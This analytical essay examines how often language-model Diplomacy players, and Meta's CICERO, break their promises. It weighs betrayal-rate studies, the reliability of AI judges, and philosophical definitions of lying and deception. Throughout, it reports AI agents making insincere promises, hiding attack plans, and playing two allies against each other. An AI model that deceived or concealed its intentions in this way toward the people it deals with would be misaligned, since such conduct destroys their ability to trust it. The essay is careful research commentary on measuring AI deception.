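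## How often do language-model Diplomacy players do what they promised?

CICERO needed millions of human messages and a purpose-built planner, but a general-purpose language model can play Diplomacy from written instructions alone. The same model makes the promises and decides whether to keep them. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, August 2025) tracked the promises of four such models and found that they broke between 35% and 51% of them on average. Some of those broken promises were probably botched orders rather than deliberate. The rates also aren't comparable with CICERO's 0.76%, which is a share of all its messages.

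### A Diplomacy player made of prompts

Duffy and colleagues built a harness, a program that describes the game to a model in text and passes its replies to the game engine. For each of the model's units, the description lists the neighbouring provinces, the nearest enemy units and the nearest supply centres to capture. The model also receives a list of possible orders, the orders from earlier turns, its current goals, its private diary and its rating of every other player, from "Enemy" to "Ally". The model needs no training on Diplomacy, and a fairly small one, with 24 billion parameters, could finish a game for about $1.

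A turn on which units move has three steps:

1. The players negotiate for three rounds. In each round, they all write at the same time, either privately or to everyone.
2. The model summarises the talks for itself, states what it intends to order, and updates its goals and its ratings of the other players.
3. The model reasons about its moves in writing and then lists an order for each unit.

If the model takes more than 30 seconds or gives an invalid order, the harness asks again. If that fails too, the unit holds.

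The prompts push the model toward conquest. The general instructions are to expand aggressively and avoid holding, and the order prompt requires the model to control 18 supply centres and adds, "Nothing else will do." The published prompts contain no instruction to keep promises.

### The link between a message and the orders

CICERO planned its orders first and then wrote messages to fit them. In the harness, models write messages first. When a model playing England offers Germany support into Sweden, it may not have settled on any orders yet, and it has only a set of goals and some diary entries in writing. Unlike CICERO's software, the harness doesn't record the plan behind most messages, so researchers can't check whether those messages matched the model's plan when it sent them.

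The main link between the talks and the orders is the summary. Its prompt asks the model to list the moves it has agreed to "and whether you intend to fulfil them". It also warns that the model won't see the full negotiation log when it writes its orders. If England leaves its promise to Germany out of the summary, it may not know about the promise a moment later. (The harness's template for describing the game does have a slot for the current round's messages, so the model may see some of them again.)

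Nothing else connects the model's messages to its orders. No filter rejects a message, and no program compares the orders with what the model said. To keep its promise, England has to record it, decide to honour it and write the support order correctly. A failure at any of these steps can count as a betrayal in the figures below.

### Two judges and four kinds of promise

Duffy and colleagues tracked eight games for each model. The tracked model always played France, mostly against small models that were weaker than the best of the four. Two instances of OpenAI's gpt-4o then acted as judges.

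The first judge picked out the promises in France's messages and sorted them into four types: defence (such as non-aggression pacts), neutrality (staying out of a conflict), offence (coordinated attacks) and support for another player's units. When it found several possible promises, the team kept only the one the judge was most confident about. The second judge compared the promise with France's orders for the same turn. It could mark the promise as broken if France attacked a player it had promised to leave alone, supported someone else's attack on that player, or failed to do what it had said.

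The share of promises that the second judge marked as broken is the betrayal rate. It averaged from 35.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. The differences between types of promise were larger than the differences between models:

| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Offence | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
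| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) give the same rates in the peer-reviewed version of the paper, so the 2026 date does not mean they tested 2026 models.

### How the mix of promises changes the ranking

A model's overall rate depends on which promises it makes as well as how often it breaks each type. Almost half of Kimi-K2's promises were offensive, and its overall rate works out as

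0.133 × 49.3% + 0.304 × 29.9% + 0.479 × 61.6% + 0.084 × 71.8% ≈ 51.2%

The next table repeats this calculation for all four models and then gives the four types equal weight.

| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Offence | Support | Betrayal rate, own mix | Betrayal rate, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 14.7% | 41.8% | 25.2% | 18.3% | 34.2% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3 | 7.9% | 48.8% | 25.6% | 17.7% | 44.2% | 49.0% |
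| Mistral-Small | 27.8% | 31.9% | 5.4% | 35.0% | 46.2% | 51.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 13.3% | 30.4% | 47.9% | 8.4% | 51.2% | 53.2% |

(For Gemini-2.5-Flash, the result is a point below the published 35.2%, probably because the published figure averages the rates of separate games.)

With equal weights, the gap between Kimi-K2 and Mistral-Small shrinks from five points to less than two. If Mistral-Small had made the same mix of promises as Kimi-K2, its rate would have been 54.7%, higher than Kimi-K2's, so we can't tell from these figures which of the two is less reliable. Gemini-2.5-Flash has the lowest rate for every type of promise, so it ranks as the most reliable of the four whatever the mix.

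Some of these percentages are probably based on few promises. Duffy and colleagues don't report how many, but a game that runs to 1925 has at most 50 turns of movement. If the team counted one promise per turn, eight games would give at most 400 promises per model, and only about 22 of Mistral-Small's would be offensive. The 95% interval for its 78.1% on offensive promises would then run from roughly 57% to 90%. The team calls the analysis preliminary.

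### Do models break the promises that limit them most?

All four models broke most of their support and offensive promises and kept most of their neutrality promises. Duffy and colleagues suggest that this shows "an emergent understanding of strategic cost", with the models keeping promises that are easy to keep and breaking those that would most restrict them.

A simpler explanation is that a player who ignores its promises will still keep most promises of neutrality but break most promises of support. Suppose France promises Germany support from Burgundy into Munich and promises England that it will stay out of the English Channel, then picks each unit's order at random from six options. The army in Burgundy gives the promised support one time in six, so France breaks its promise to Germany 83% of the time. Only the fleet in Brest can enter the Channel, and it does so one time in six, so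 France breaks its promise to England 17% of the time. With these invented numbers, a player with no grasp of strategy produces much the same pattern as the four models.

Support may not be the most restrictive promise, either, since it ties up one unit for one turn. A promise of neutrality toward a weak neighbour can rule out France's best attacks for years, but the second judge checks only the current turn.

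Support orders are also the hardest to write. The prompt lists the supports that France's units can give each other, with a note that supports for other players' units are not included. France has to work those out from the map and write them in the correct notation. Across the models that Duffy and colleagues benchmarked, the game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of orders. They report that models seldom used support orders and often got them wrong when they did. Adding an explanation of support and twelve examples to the prompt did little to raise their success rate.

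A rejected support order becomes a hold, which the second judge can count as a failure to act. The four models broke 72% of their support promises on average and kept about 28%. They must therefore have tried to keep about a third of these promises if 14% of their attempts were invalid, or 56% if half were. Invalid orders could account for a good part of the failures, but even at the higher rate the models made no attempt to keep 44% of their support promises.

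Legal support orders can fail too, and only about half of the orders to support a move succeeded. The judge's prompt refers to France's "actions" without specifying whether that means orders or results, so France may have received some of the blame for a partner's mistake.

Training may remove part of this problem. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines models that learned Diplomacy by trial and error. A language model that helped with the analysis generated the hypothesis that trouble with the order-submission tool, which had led to invalid orders, decreased during training. Another hypothesis it generated was that the players used messages to hide aggressive intentions. Both need checking against the games.

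The tracked models also broke more promises to their neighbours. Duffy and colleagues note that neighbours are both natural early allies and later competitors. But France can attack or support a player only where its units can reach, so it has more chances to break promises to neighbours anyway.

A fairer test would compare how often France gives an order after promising it with how often it gives the same order in the same position without a promise. The harness could run this test because it can replay a single turn dozens of times under different conditions. Duffy and colleagues used that feature to study prompts and persuasion.

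The differences between models within one type of promise are more informative. Kimi-K2 broke 29.9% of its neutrality promises and Gemini-2.5-Flash broke 10.4%. Clumsy support orders can't easily explain this gap, since a unit that holds by default attacks nobody. Kimi-K2 also seems unlikely to have had many more units to attack with, because the two models had similar benchmark scores (40.6 and 39.5). Kimi-K2 was probably more prone to attack players it had promised to leave alone, at least when it played France against weaker models.

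### How reliable are the judges?

Duffy and colleagues tested their method on 50 messages with three judges, which agreed 84% of the time. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The judges' kappa was 0.5, which implies pₑ was about 68%, the rate at which two judges would agree by chance if each put 80% of the messages in the same category. A kappa of 0.5 is moderate, and Duffy and colleagues take it as support for their method.

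However, all three judges were gpt-4o, run with different amounts of randomness, so the test measured how consistently gpt-4o repeats its own judgments. If gpt-4o always mistakes a suggestion for a promise, all three judges will make the same mistake and agree.

The prompts make this kind of mistake likely. The first judge has to treat phrases such as "Let's…" and "We should…" as implicit agreements. If France writes "We should attack Germany" and England says no, the judge may still count France's message as a promise, which France then breaks if it doesn't attack. Conditional offers also count as promises, but the second judge's prompt contains only the promises and the subsequent actions, which may not show whether England met France's condition. France may also make an offer in the first round of talks and withdraw it in the third.

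Sometimes a model promises an order that the rules don't allow. In one game, OpenAI's o3, playing Russia, told Kimi-K2, playing Turkey, to disband Turkey's fleet in Syria, and Turkey replied that it "will order F SYR D". Players can't disband units during a movement turn, so a strict judge could mark the promise as broken even though Turkey was surrendering as sincerely as it could.

Comparing the judge's labels with people's would show how often the judge is right. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) did this for tactics such as apologies and reassurance in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*. Three experts labelled 128 messages from human games, and the team compared their labels with those of several small models. The models did poorly when given only the question, and much better when also given definitions and examples. Without a similar check, nobody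 can correct the betrayal rates for the judges' errors. Wongkamjan and colleagues' expert labels made that correction possible for CICERO's rates.

### Why these rates can't be set beside CICERO's

CICERO's 0.76% is a share of all messages, including those that promise nothing, while the 35% to 51% for the other models is the share of promises they broke. The figures therefore don't show that CICERO was about fifty times as reliable.

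CICERO's rate per promise depends on how many of its 6,960 messages to people contained a promise that Wongkamjan and colleagues' software could check. That number is unknown, but the table shows what the 53 flagged messages would amount to at different shares:

| Share of CICERO's messages with a checkable promise | Promises | Flagged as broken |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,392 | 3.8% |
| 10% | 696 | 7.6% |
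| 6.7% | 469 | 11% |
| 2% | 139 | 38% |

The third row uses the share of human utterances in Wongkamjan and colleagues' annotated games that completely described a move. CICERO would match even Gemini-2.5-Flash's 35.2% only if about 2% of its messages contained a checkable promise, which seems low for an agent that talked about its plans so much. CICERO therefore probably kept its word more often than the 2025 models.

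Even a rate per promise would not be a fair comparison, because the CICERO count covers particular orders, while Duffy and colleagues' judges also counted neutrality and loose suggestions. In addition, CICERO wrote to people, while the other models wrote mostly to small models and always played France.

*What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, a 2026 study of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, shows how much the choice of denominator can affect a measured difference in deception. Its agents gathered resources in a simulation and could write to each other freely. Agents with shared goals deceived others in 28.65% of their messages, compared with 21.65% for agents with competing goals. The difference was 0.65 standard deviations when the researchers counted per message, but 2.22 when they counted per opportunity to deceive. Competitive agents often stopped writing and hoarded resources instead, so they passed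 up many chances to deceive.

### What negotiation does to the orders

Talking lets a model make promises it can break, and may also make it play worse. In *SPIN-Bench*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested language models on planning puzzles, board games and Diplomacy, and observed that a lot of social interaction could make the reasoning of o1, one of the strongest planners in their tests, less coherent. A model that reasons less coherently might give orders that help neither its allies nor itself. Later models may cope better than o1, which dates from 2024.

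SPIN-Bench also had a judge model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, score how well each player's messages fit its stated negotiation strategy. This score comes closer than the betrayal rate to measuring whether a player's messages matched its plans when it sent them, but a strategy such as "stay friendly with Germany" is much vaguer than CICERO's lists of orders.

Duffy and colleagues found a different sign that negotiation changes how a strong model plays. o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points in games without negotiation (p = 0.021), but by only 0.65 points in games with it (p = 0.79). They suspect that o3's good relations with other players made it less likely to take their territory. If so, o3's diplomacy constrained its orders. But Kimi-K2 may instead have gained more from negotiating than o3 did, and the team didn't track o3's promises.

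If players usually do what they announce, their messages should help an observer predict their orders. In October 2026, *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* tested this by having models predict the other players' orders with or without the messages that one player had sent or received that turn. The messages did not increase the share of exactly correct predictions for a model trained for the task, and they increased it by only about one percentage point for a second version. OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol did better with the messages, but it also improved when the researchers blanked out the text, so its gain may not have come from the words.

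CICERO's dialogue-conditional action model, by contrast, depended so heavily on messages that a single false one could reverse its prediction. The new result could mean that players' messages contain little information about their orders, that the models failed to use the information in them, or that most of what players announced could already be predicted from the board. In each case, such a model does little to help a player interpret promises.

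### Comparing private plans with words and moves

A private diary might reveal whether a model already planned to break a promise when making it. Duffy and colleagues give an example in which Kimi-K2, playing France, sends Italy an ultimatum in the fall of 1906. If Italy pulls back two armies, France will move its army from Piedmont to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarised zone in the Alps. Italy complies. In the spring of 1908, France invades, and writes in its diary that the army in Tuscany "is positioned to threaten Italy" and can move on to Rome.

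Duffy and colleagues call this a betrayal, and Italy had good reason to agree. But France did have an army in Tuscany, as it had announced, and the attack came three movement turns after the ultimatum. A judge that checks only the current turn would probably mark the promise about Tuscany as kept. The quoted diary entry explains the attack but doesn't show whether France was already planning it in 1906.

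To answer that, researchers need to know what the model planned before it spoke. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected such plans from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick in six games simpler than Diplomacy. Groups of five agents played ten rounds. In each round, an agent privately wrote down what it would do and what it would announce, then made its announcement, heard the others' and acted. The team could therefore detect mismatches both in what an agent announced and in what it did.

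How often a model departed from its announcements depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never did in a game where the reward depends on the group's lowest effort, but did 61.9% of the time in one where somebody has to make a sacrifice for the whole group. GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 15.3% to 96.7%, and Llama-4-Maverick's from 10.2% to 98.6%. Because the rates vary this much, a model's betrayal rate in Diplomacy is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

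In the games with the highest rates, more than 90% of the broken announcements already contradicted the player's private plan. However, in the game where one player has to make a sacrifice for everyone, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's broken announcements did. When it broke its word there, it had usually announced its real plan and then acted differently. CICERO's promises could fail in the same way when a later message changed its plan.

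Agents can break most of their announcements without harming anyone. In one game, five diners split the bill equally, which tempts each to order the expensive dish. Llama-4-Maverick broke 98.4% of its announcements by saying it would order the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. The five Llama agents ended up better off than five GPT-5.2 agents, which broke 96.7% of theirs and all ordered the expensive dish.

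The way researchers ask for a plan may also affect the results. Shi and colleagues asked each agent separately for its intended action and its planned announcement, which suggests that the two might differ. Duffy and colleagues' summary prompt has the same weakness because it asks whether the model intends to fulfil its agreements. The prompts in the GPT-5.4 study avoided this by not mentioning deception or strategy, but the agents still sent deceptive messages. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), 44% of agents' announcements about their next turn were false when the rules didn't permit lying, and 65% when they did. These figures include bluffs, in which an agent threatened to attack and then didn't.

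Other 2026 studies found players hiding their plans without making a promise. In *Age of LLM* (2026), two models fight a simulated war and can send a message with each set of actions. When a player built a nuclear missile silo, its message mentioned anything nuclear only 14% of the time, and 36% of the time it was placid or about the economy. A promise tracker would have nothing to check in such messages. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) describes more direct deception in a simulated nuclear crisis, where GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash signalled intentions that they did not mean to follow.

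Researchers could apply Shi and colleagues' method to Diplomacy without much new work. Duffy and colleagues already have each model state, after the talks, its intended orders and whether it will honour its agreements, and they have released their code and game data. Comparing those statements with the final orders would separate the promises a model had decided to break from the ones it meant to keep but didn't. To find out what a model was planning when it made a promise, researchers would also have to ask for its intended orders before each message.

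## When does a broken announcement count as deception?

Some definitions of deception require an intention to deceive, while others depend mainly on what the listener ends up believing. So even a complete record of a player's plans, messages and orders would not settle whether the player deceived anyone. The dispute over CICERO's honesty is partly about these definitions and partly about what its planner was doing during a few messages in one game.

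### Five ways to leave an ally with the wrong idea

England has a fleet in Norway, and Germany is about to attack Sweden. England could mislead Germany in any of these ways:

| Case | What England does | What Germany ends up believing | What England intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording error | Plans to support the attack on Sweden but writes "Denmark" | England will support a move to Denmark | To tell Germany the real plan |
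| Unannounced change of plan | Promises support, then decides to defend the North Sea and says nothing | Support is coming | To give the support, at the time of writing |
| Selective silence | Plans to attack Denmark, which Germany owns, and only asks Germany about France | Nothing new, but Germany still assumes Denmark is safe | To keep the attack secret |
| Failed order | Promises support but writes the order incorrectly | Support is coming | To give the support |
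| Promise never meant | Promises support while planning to hold | Support is coming | To make Germany rely on the promise |

### What the definitions require

No definition of lying is universally accepted. The most widely accepted one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), is telling another person something you believe to be false, intending them to believe it. Of the five cases, only the promise England never meant to keep is a lie by this definition.

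A lie doesn't have to be false. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is elsewhere, but the comrade turns out to be there. The prisoner has lied without deceiving the guards about where the comrade is. England does the same if it promises support while planning to hold, then changes its mind and gives the support.

The traditional definition of deceiving is intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that you know or believe to be false. Deceiving has to succeed, so if Germany sees through England's promise, England has lied but not deceived. Deceiving also doesn't require a false statement, or any statement. In the encyclopedia's example, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex this week, and she replies that her ex has been ill for two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with her ex the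 night before. CICERO's question to Russia about an army in Norway could mislead in the same way, because it left out the fleet bound for the Barents Sea.

Philosophers disagree about whether someone can deceive by accident. Some think it is possible, but many reserve "deceive" for intended cases and use "mislead" for unintended ones.

They also disagree about lies that nobody expects to be believed. On one account, a liar has to guarantee the truth of what they say, so two cynical negotiators who both expect false statements about their prices aren't lying to each other. If all negotiation in Diplomacy were like this, the game would have no lies. But a player who gives up a unit's move to support an ally is relying on what the ally said, and many promises are made to invite that reliance.

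Under the traditional definition of lying, a person can't lie to something they believe is not a person, and the encyclopedia's examples of such things include robots. Players in Wongkamjan and colleagues' games marked 273 of their messages to CICERO as lies, but many of those would not meet this definition if the senders had already recognised that they were writing to CICERO. The messages could still be attempts to deceive, at least if CICERO can have beliefs.

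Park and colleagues wanted a definition that didn't depend on whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions. On their definition, a system deceives when it regularly gives others false beliefs and this serves some end other than telling the truth. The first condition is meant to exclude accidents. The second requires that the false beliefs help explain how the system gets some result, such as winning a game, pleasing a user or imitating text. This definition applies better to patterns of behavior than to single messages.

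*Lying and deception in games* distinguishes lying, deception and damage in game theory. Identifying a lie requires only an accepted meaning for the message. Identifying deception requires a model of how the audience interprets the message, and identifying damage requires looking at the consequences. The Llama agents that announced an expensive dish and then ordered a cheap one broke their word without harming the group.

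The next table applies the definitions to the five cases. Its last column gives the narrower test Wongkamjan and colleagues used to count broken commitments.

| Case | Traditional lie | Traditional deception | Deception for Park and colleagues | Broken commitment for Wongkamjan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording error | No | No | No, if accidental | Yes |
| Unannounced change of plan | No | Only if England stays quiet to keep Germany relying on it | If part of a pattern that serves England | Yes |
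| Selective silence | No | Yes, if Germany's false belief results from it | If part of a pattern that serves England | No |
| Failed order | No | No | No, if accidental | Yes |
| Promise never meant | Yes | Yes, if Germany believes it | If part of a pattern that serves England | Yes, unless England gives the support after all |

A count of broken commitments therefore includes honest mistakes and leaves out silence, so it isn't a count of lies and doesn't measure deception under either of the other definitions.

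### Deception without deceptive intent

Wongkamjan and colleagues nevertheless treat a broken commitment as a form of deception, even when the player only changed plans. When Germany agrees to move to Sweden but goes to Denmark, they accept that Germany may not have intended to deceive anyone. They still call this deception because it alters England's beliefs and affects its decisions.

This is a sensible choice for a study that can't observe intentions, but the reasoning is a little too broad. Every informative message, true or false, alters beliefs and affects decisions. When Germany agreed to go to Sweden, England's belief about Germany's plan was correct, and it became false only when Germany changed the plan.

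If Germany deceived England, it did so by what it left unsaid afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that deception normally creates a new false belief but doesn't have to. Letting England keep a belief that Germany knows is out of date could also count. Germany's reason for staying quiet would then matter. It would have intended to deceive if it wanted the English fleet to stay busy, but it may have just run out of time or forgotten about England.

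*We need to talk about Cicero* makes a similar distinction using two versions of a story about people looking for a flat together. In the first, one of them secretly signs a lease elsewhere and keeps pretending to search. In the second, they both sign a lease in good faith, and a week later one is offered a dream job in another town. The essay treats the second case as a real change of mind. It adds that this person should tell their housemate promptly, so the housemate can make other plans, and that saying nothing for weeks would be quite different.

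The essay therefore objects to Park and colleagues' account, under which an honest commitment must be honest when made and then upheld. Under that account, a player who tells Germany "Sorry, France is attacking me, I can't support you after all" has failed to make an honest commitment. This seems too strict, because although Germany loses the support, it can still change its orders and has no false belief left to act on.

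### What CICERO's makers said

The CICERO paper claims that the team controlled the agent's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Almost immediately afterward, Brown and colleagues admit that CICERO occasionally contradicted its plans. Meta (2022) told the public that the plan controls the language model, which tells other players about CICERO's plans. According to *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, the company's promotional video went further and called CICERO "fundamentally honest and fundamentally collaborative".

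Mike Lewis, a member of the team, made the best-known statement when he wrote on Twitter that CICERO is "designed to never intentionally backstab". Park and colleagues report this as a claim that CICERO would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. They leave out "designed to" and Lewis's next sentence, "However, sometimes it changes its mind", which *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes. Lewis was describing a design and admitted that CICERO might not do what it had said.

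In the Reddit session, a team member posting as MetaAI_Official made the same distinction, writing that CICERO may change its mind but "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". Adam Lerer wrote elsewhere that the team had "abandoned" deception, partly because CICERO was bad at judging how much a lie would hurt it later. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* raises the possibility, based on that word, that the team had first tried to make CICERO deceptive. Lerer's wording suggests that they considered it, but the paper doesn't describe a deceptive version.

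Taipei Times (2024) reported that when AFP asked Meta about the criticism in May 2024, the company did not contest the claim that CICERO had deceived players. Meta said that CICERO was "purely a research project", trained only to play Diplomacy, and that it had no plans to use the research in its products. This reply addressed concerns about where the technology might be used, but not whether its makers had described CICERO accurately.

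### The critics' transcripts

Park and colleagues searched the records of CICERO's games and found many examples of deception that the CICERO paper had not mentioned. They conclude that CICERO was "an expert liar". Their main examples are an invented girlfriend, a demilitarised zone and a promise to England about the North Sea. The last two come from the same game, in which CICERO played France and finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

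In the demilitarised-zone example, CICERO agreed with England to keep a zone free of units, then soon proposed to Germany a joint attack on England. Park and colleagues call this a betrayal but don't claim CICERO planned it when it made the agreement. This looks like the unannounced change of plan in the table. The agreement affected CICERO's planning only by changing which orders were likely in the current turn, so CICERO could drop it as soon as an attack looked slightly better.

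Park and colleagues give a similar case in which CICERO, as Austria, broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When Russia asked why, CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to take its gains in Turkey and then attack Austria. They treat this as CICERO explaining its deception. The reply is weak evidence of why CICERO attacked, though, because the dialogue model received the planned orders but not the planner's reasons for choosing them. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* describes another game in which CICERO, as Turkey, announced a real move but gave a dubious reason. It said its fleet had to enter the Black Sea to support an ally into Romania, although it was already supporting that ally from Bulgaria.

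The girlfriend example is a different kind of false statement. CICERO's infrastructure went down for ten minutes, and when the game resumed, a player asked where it had been. CICERO replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Emily Dinan, a member of the team, posted the exchange on Twitter and found it funny.

CICERO's intent didn't include anything about phone calls, so this message neither matched nor contradicted its plan. The dialogue model was trained on messages from people who explain their absences, and it wrote a plausible explanation without any information about the real reason. The traditional definition of a lie requires the speaker to believe the statement is false, so it fits badly here, since CICERO had no belief about where it had been. A looser definition of deception in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires only that the speaker not believe the statement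 is true, but the speaker must still intend to cause the false belief.

Park and colleagues say in an appendix that CICERO's goal in this exchange was to win by building up trust. This is hard to reconcile with CICERO's planner, which did not model trust over the rest of a game. Their definition of deception doesn't require such a goal, because it also covers systems that spread false beliefs by imitating text. CICERO did tend to make up personal details, and players who believed them had a false idea of whom they were dealing with. Meta also chose not to tell players in advance that a particular opponent was an AI. Brown and colleagues explain that they wanted to see whether CICERO could pass as a person, and that players might otherwise have singled it out. The false belief that CICERO was human was therefore part of the experiment, regardless of what CICERO said about having a girlfriend.

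### Testing the North Sea case

The North Sea promise is the strongest of these examples because CICERO seems to have planned the betrayal before making the promise. In Park and colleagues' account, CICERO first decided with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England there if anyone invaded. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that, given this order, a change of mind can't explain the betrayal.

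*We need to talk about Cicero* describes the first step more cautiously, as a question to Germany about which of them should advance on the North Sea. In this account, CICERO then agreed to support England there and told Germany to move in, remarking that "England thinks I'm supporting him". The question may reflect a hostile plan, but it isn't yet a decision.

CICERO's design allows at least three explanations of the promise to England:

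- **The plan changed twice.** CICERO may have planned an attack, switched to supporting England while they were talking, and switched back when it returned to Germany. Its promise would then have matched its plan when it sent it.
- **The promise contradicted the plan.** CICERO may have planned an attack throughout, while the dialogue model wrote a promise that didn't fit. The filter meant to catch such messages missed 7 of 20 in the team's test.
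- **The plan didn't cover the promise.** A promise to defend England *if* someone invades may not correspond to any order for the current turn. Neither the intent nor the filter would then have constrained it.

CICERO could change plans twice in quick succession because it replanned after every message, and talking to England made supporting England more likely under the anchor policy. Suppose attacking England had an expected score 0.005 higher than supporting it. With CICERO's penalty of 0.003 log τ, the plan would switch to support once the anchor policy made support about 5.3 times as likely as the attack, because 0.003 × log(5.3) ≈ 0.005. A promising reply from Germany could then raise the value of the attack and switch the plan back.

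This explanation works only if what other players say strongly affects CICERO's plans. Jonathan May, who helped study CICERO's games against people, told USC Viterbi that CICERO "doesn't significantly react to what other players are saying". He was describing CICERO's play in general, and Meta's published examples show some plans changing after a single reply. But if May is broadly right, a double change of plan is less likely and a false promise more likely.

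So Park and colleagues are wrong that a change of mind can't explain the messages, though the sequence of the messages makes that explanation less likely. The transcript alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Knowing the intent behind the promise would help a great deal. If the intent included an order to support England, the promise was sincere when CICERO sent it, and if it included an attack, the promise was insincere. Without a log of the intents, researchers could run the released code on the same position and conversations to see how often the plan changes.

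The remark to Germany is damaging under all three explanations. In it, CICERO correctly described England's false belief and used that belief to encourage Germany to attack. A person who did this and left England uncorrected would be deceiving England, even if the original promise had been sincere. CICERO's dialogue model had access to the conversations with both players, so it had enough information to copy what people write when playing two allies against each other. The remark doesn't show that the planner had arranged the situation.

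### Can CICERO premeditate?

A person who premeditates this kind of betrayal plans to promise England support, wait for England to relax, and then attack. CICERO's planner cannot represent that sequence. It chooses only orders for the current turn, not messages, so it never compares the results of a false promise with those of a true one.

It can, however, hold a plan to attack England while CICERO is talking to England. The attack is then premeditated, but the lie is not. This distinction affects what the example shows about CICERO's abilities. An agent that can plan a lie several turns ahead could look for situations in which lying would help it, whereas CICERO could only make use of such a situation once it arose.

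It could also create one by accident. Suppose CICERO is England, and can either keep the peace with Germany or attack Denmark. Peace is worth 0.160 in expected score. The attack is worth 0.190 if Denmark is undefended and 0.130 if Germany defends it. With invented numbers, the choice changes as follows:

| | Before England's promise | After Germany's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Germany defends Denmark | 60% | 20% |
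| Expected score from attacking | 0.154 | 0.178 |
| Penalty for attacking instead of keeping the peace | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Attack, after the penalty | 0.144 | 0.168 |
| Keep the peace | **0.160** | 0.160 |
| CICERO's choice | Peace | Attack |

At first, CICERO plans to keep the peace and truthfully tells Germany that Denmark is safe. Germany replies that it will send its units east. CICERO now expects Denmark to be undefended, so it attacks. The planner never intended to deceive Germany, but the attack is worthwhile only because Germany believed CICERO's promise.

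In the Denmark case, the attack is worthwhile because of Germany's false belief, which comes close to Park and colleagues' idea of false beliefs as a means to an outcome. When England instead drops a promise because France has threatened the North Sea, Germany's trust is of no use to England. To find out whether CICERO's attacks systematically depended on such false beliefs, researchers could rerun its planner with and without its own promise and the recipient's reply, and see whether attacks on that recipient are less common without them.

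The commentator Gwern, quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, argues that honesty is "a system-level property", so a system built from honest components can still be deceptive. Gwern also suspected that training had taught CICERO to favour statements that tend to create opportunities for betrayal. The post's author replies that CICERO's dialogue model was not part of the training through self-play. That rules out the most direct way CICERO could have learned to favour such statements, but replanning alone is enough to produce the Denmark example.

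### Choosing messages by their effect

CICERO's value filter is another route to deception, because it discards messages expected to hurt CICERO's position. Brown and colleagues describe their two strategic filters as explicitly choosing messages that strengthen the partner's belief that CICERO will take its planned action, and that influence the partner's behaviour to CICERO's benefit. The first aim favours true beliefs about CICERO's plan, while the second favours any belief that is useful to CICERO, whether true or false.

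Suppose CICERO plans to attack Germany and has eight candidate messages. Three reveal the attack, four are harmless, and one falsely promises peace. If CICERO picked one at random, it would send the false promise 12.5% of the time. The value filter removes the three that reveal the attack, which raises the chance to 20%. The filter makes the lie more likely even though nobody planned it and no part of CICERO had to represent it as a lie.

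This pressure is fairly weak because the value filter rarely applied and the intent filter would often have caught the false promise. The expert review of CICERO's self-play games also found no blocked lies that would have helped it.

Selection of this kind is more likely to produce silence than lies. Goff told Vice that CICERO would usually answer a specific question honestly. That would make its silence less serious, because a suspicious neighbour could ask. But according to Markus Zijlstra, CICERO often went quiet before an attack, so a neighbour who asked might have got no answer.

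*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* cites CICERO as an example of an agent that learned to hide information without an explicit model of its opponent. It contrasts this with deception that targets how another agent draws conclusions. CICERO doesn't fit either category neatly. It predicts each opponent's orders, and its value filter recalculates them for each candidate message, but it doesn't represent what the opponent believes or whether that belief is true. It can therefore rank a message higher because it predicts Germany will respond by leaving Denmark open, without representing that Germany will do so by mistake.

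Whether this amounts to an intention depends on one's theory of mind. Park and colleagues discuss a family of theories on which a system has beliefs and goals if its behavior can't be explained without them. Observers can see only the behavior of most systems, but CICERO's designers published its components. Replanning, imitation and filtering seem to explain its false promises without assuming a desire to deceive. This weakens the case for intention but doesn't affect the case for deception under Park and colleagues' own definition, which requires a pattern of behavior.

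They haven't quite shown a pattern either, because they picked examples from many transcripts without giving a rate, and their two most serious cases come from one game. Based on counts from games against people, CICERO appears to have broken specific promises less often than people did, and USC Viterbi reports that it was less deceptive than the human players. USC Viterbi also says that people were more "intentionally" deceptive, but this is harder to support because people labelled their own lies and CICERO did not. "Expert liar" therefore seems too strong. "Largely honest" is a fair description of CICERO's promises about its current orders, but less so of its silences, its excuses and its dealings with two players at once.

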